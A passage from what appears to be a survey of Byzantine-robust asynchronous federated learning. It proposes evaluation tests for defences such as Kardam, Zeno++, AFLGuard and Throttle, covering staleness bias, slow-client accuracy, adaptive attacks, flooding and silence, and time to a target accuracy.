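BASGD appears 4.7 points worse than Dahan and Levy's method at a step size of 0.01, but 88 points better at a step size of 1. BASGD averages several gradients before each step, so it takes fewer steps and can use larger ones. Gao and colleagues report using only a step size of 0.01 in their experiments, which may have hurt BASGD's results. Otsuka and colleagues chose step sizes with no attack present, as an operator who doesn't know the attack in advance would have to.

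### Test 2: rejection of honest updates by staleness

In a simulation, the tester knows which clients are honest and can count how many of their updates the server rejects. The tester should count these separately for each range of staleness. Suppose fast clients send 80% of the honest updates and slow clients send 20%, and the server rejects 10% of the fast clients' updates and 80% of the slow clients'. The overall rejection rate for honest updates is 24%, which could make the filter seem strict but fair to both groups.

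If a filter's rejection rate climbs with staleness, the filter is treating late updates as attacks. If it rejects honest and Byzantine updates at similar rates, as in Yang and Li's counts, it isn't detecting the attack. Yang and Li didn't separate their counts by staleness, and neither did Damaskinos and colleagues when they reported rejection rates for Kardam, or Xie and colleagues for Zeno++.

Some defences shrink updates instead of rejecting them. For these, the tester can record what fraction of each honest update's length the server applies after any weighting for age or frequency. Throttle needs this test because it never rejects an update but can give it almost no weight.

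### Test 3: accuracy on slow clients' data

Average accuracy over the whole test set can hide a model's failure on one group's data. If only slow clients hold one of ten classes and the model never learns it, overall accuracy falls from 90% to 81% when the other nine classes are unaffected. A tester might attribute that drop to the accuracy normally lost by using robust aggregation, even though accuracy on the missing class is zero.

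To check whether a defence suppresses honest updates from slow clients, the tester can give certain classes only to those clients, as Ma and colleagues did, and report accuracy on those classes separately. The defence fails if this accuracy is much lower than in plain asynchronous training with the same clients. A less extreme split, in which slow clients hold most but not all examples of a class, would be closer to many real services.

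Ma and colleagues ran their experiment without attackers or a Byzantine defence. Gao and colleagues, Yang and Li, and Otsuka and colleagues report accuracy only for the whole test set. A simulation with random staleness can't reveal the problem, because no client in it is slower than the others.

### Test 4: attacks that know the defence

The next step is to test the defence against attacks designed for it. The attacker knows the rule and its settings and looks for the most harmful update that the server will still accept. Against a filter, a simple attack reverses an honest update and searches for the length at which it does the most damage without being rejected. Against AFLGuard, this search finds the short reversed updates that pass when the threshold is above 1.

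A defence fails if there is a large gap between its results under ordinary and adaptive attacks, as there is for Kardam on Fashion-MNIST. Fang et al. and Gao et al. both report adaptive attacks, but each group designed its attack against its own method. Yang and Li used LIE and Fall of Empires, which exploit knowledge of honest gradients but aren't designed for a particular server.

A fair comparison needs a separate adaptive attack for each defence. It also needs a run with no defence, to confirm that the attack does harm. In the Tiny-ImageNet result, for example, every defence but one appeared to survive an attack that had no effect on undefended training.

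### Test 5: flooding and silence

Otsuka and colleagues tested flooding by multiplying the Byzantine clients' normal reporting rate by $\rho=1$, 3, 10 and 30. Adding $\rho=0$ would test silence, where these clients never report. A tester should also try keeping one Byzantine client silent while the others flood, because this combination could stall a Throttle round.

Every run in the sweep should include the same number of honest updates. Otsuka and colleagues ended each run after 16,000 honest updates, so total arrivals grew from about 24,000 at $\rho=1$ to about 260,000 at $\rho=30$. If they had stopped every run after 24,000 arrivals, only about 1,500 would have been honest at $\rho=30$. Accuracy could then have dropped simply because the model was trained on too little honest data.

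Under flooding, a defence fails when accuracy collapses above some flooding rate, and the reported results should include that rate. Under silence, the server may stop making steps, or its steps may become so small that the model barely changes. Both failures are easy to miss in a chart of accuracy against server steps, because a stalled server adds no points to it. Otsuka and colleagues report a flooding sweep but no silence sweep. Gao and colleagues report neither, nor do Yang and Li.

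### Test 6: time to a target accuracy

Since speed is the reason for training asynchronously, the last test measures how long a defence takes to reach a useful accuracy. Suppose one update arrives per second. Method A takes a step on every arrival and reaches 90% accuracy after 10,000 steps. Method B waits for ten updates before each step and reaches 90% after 1,500 steps. A is faster, taking 10,000 seconds to B's 15,000, although B looks far better on a chart of accuracy against steps.

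The measured time should include the server's computing time and any work that clients have to discard. The tester should time both the asynchronous defence and a synchronous robust method on the same clients, with and without an attack. If the asynchronous defence is no faster than the synchronous one, it has lost its main advantage. The tester should report a run that never reaches the target as a failure rather than leave it out of an average.

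Published measurements cover parts of this. Cox and colleagues report accuracy after a fixed time, and Yang and Li report the time for a fixed number of passes over the data. Nguyen and colleagues measured the number of client trips needed to reach a target accuracy, but without attackers. Otsuka and colleagues plot loss against the number of gradients computed, including the ones Throttle discards, so their plots account for wasted work but not for time spent waiting.
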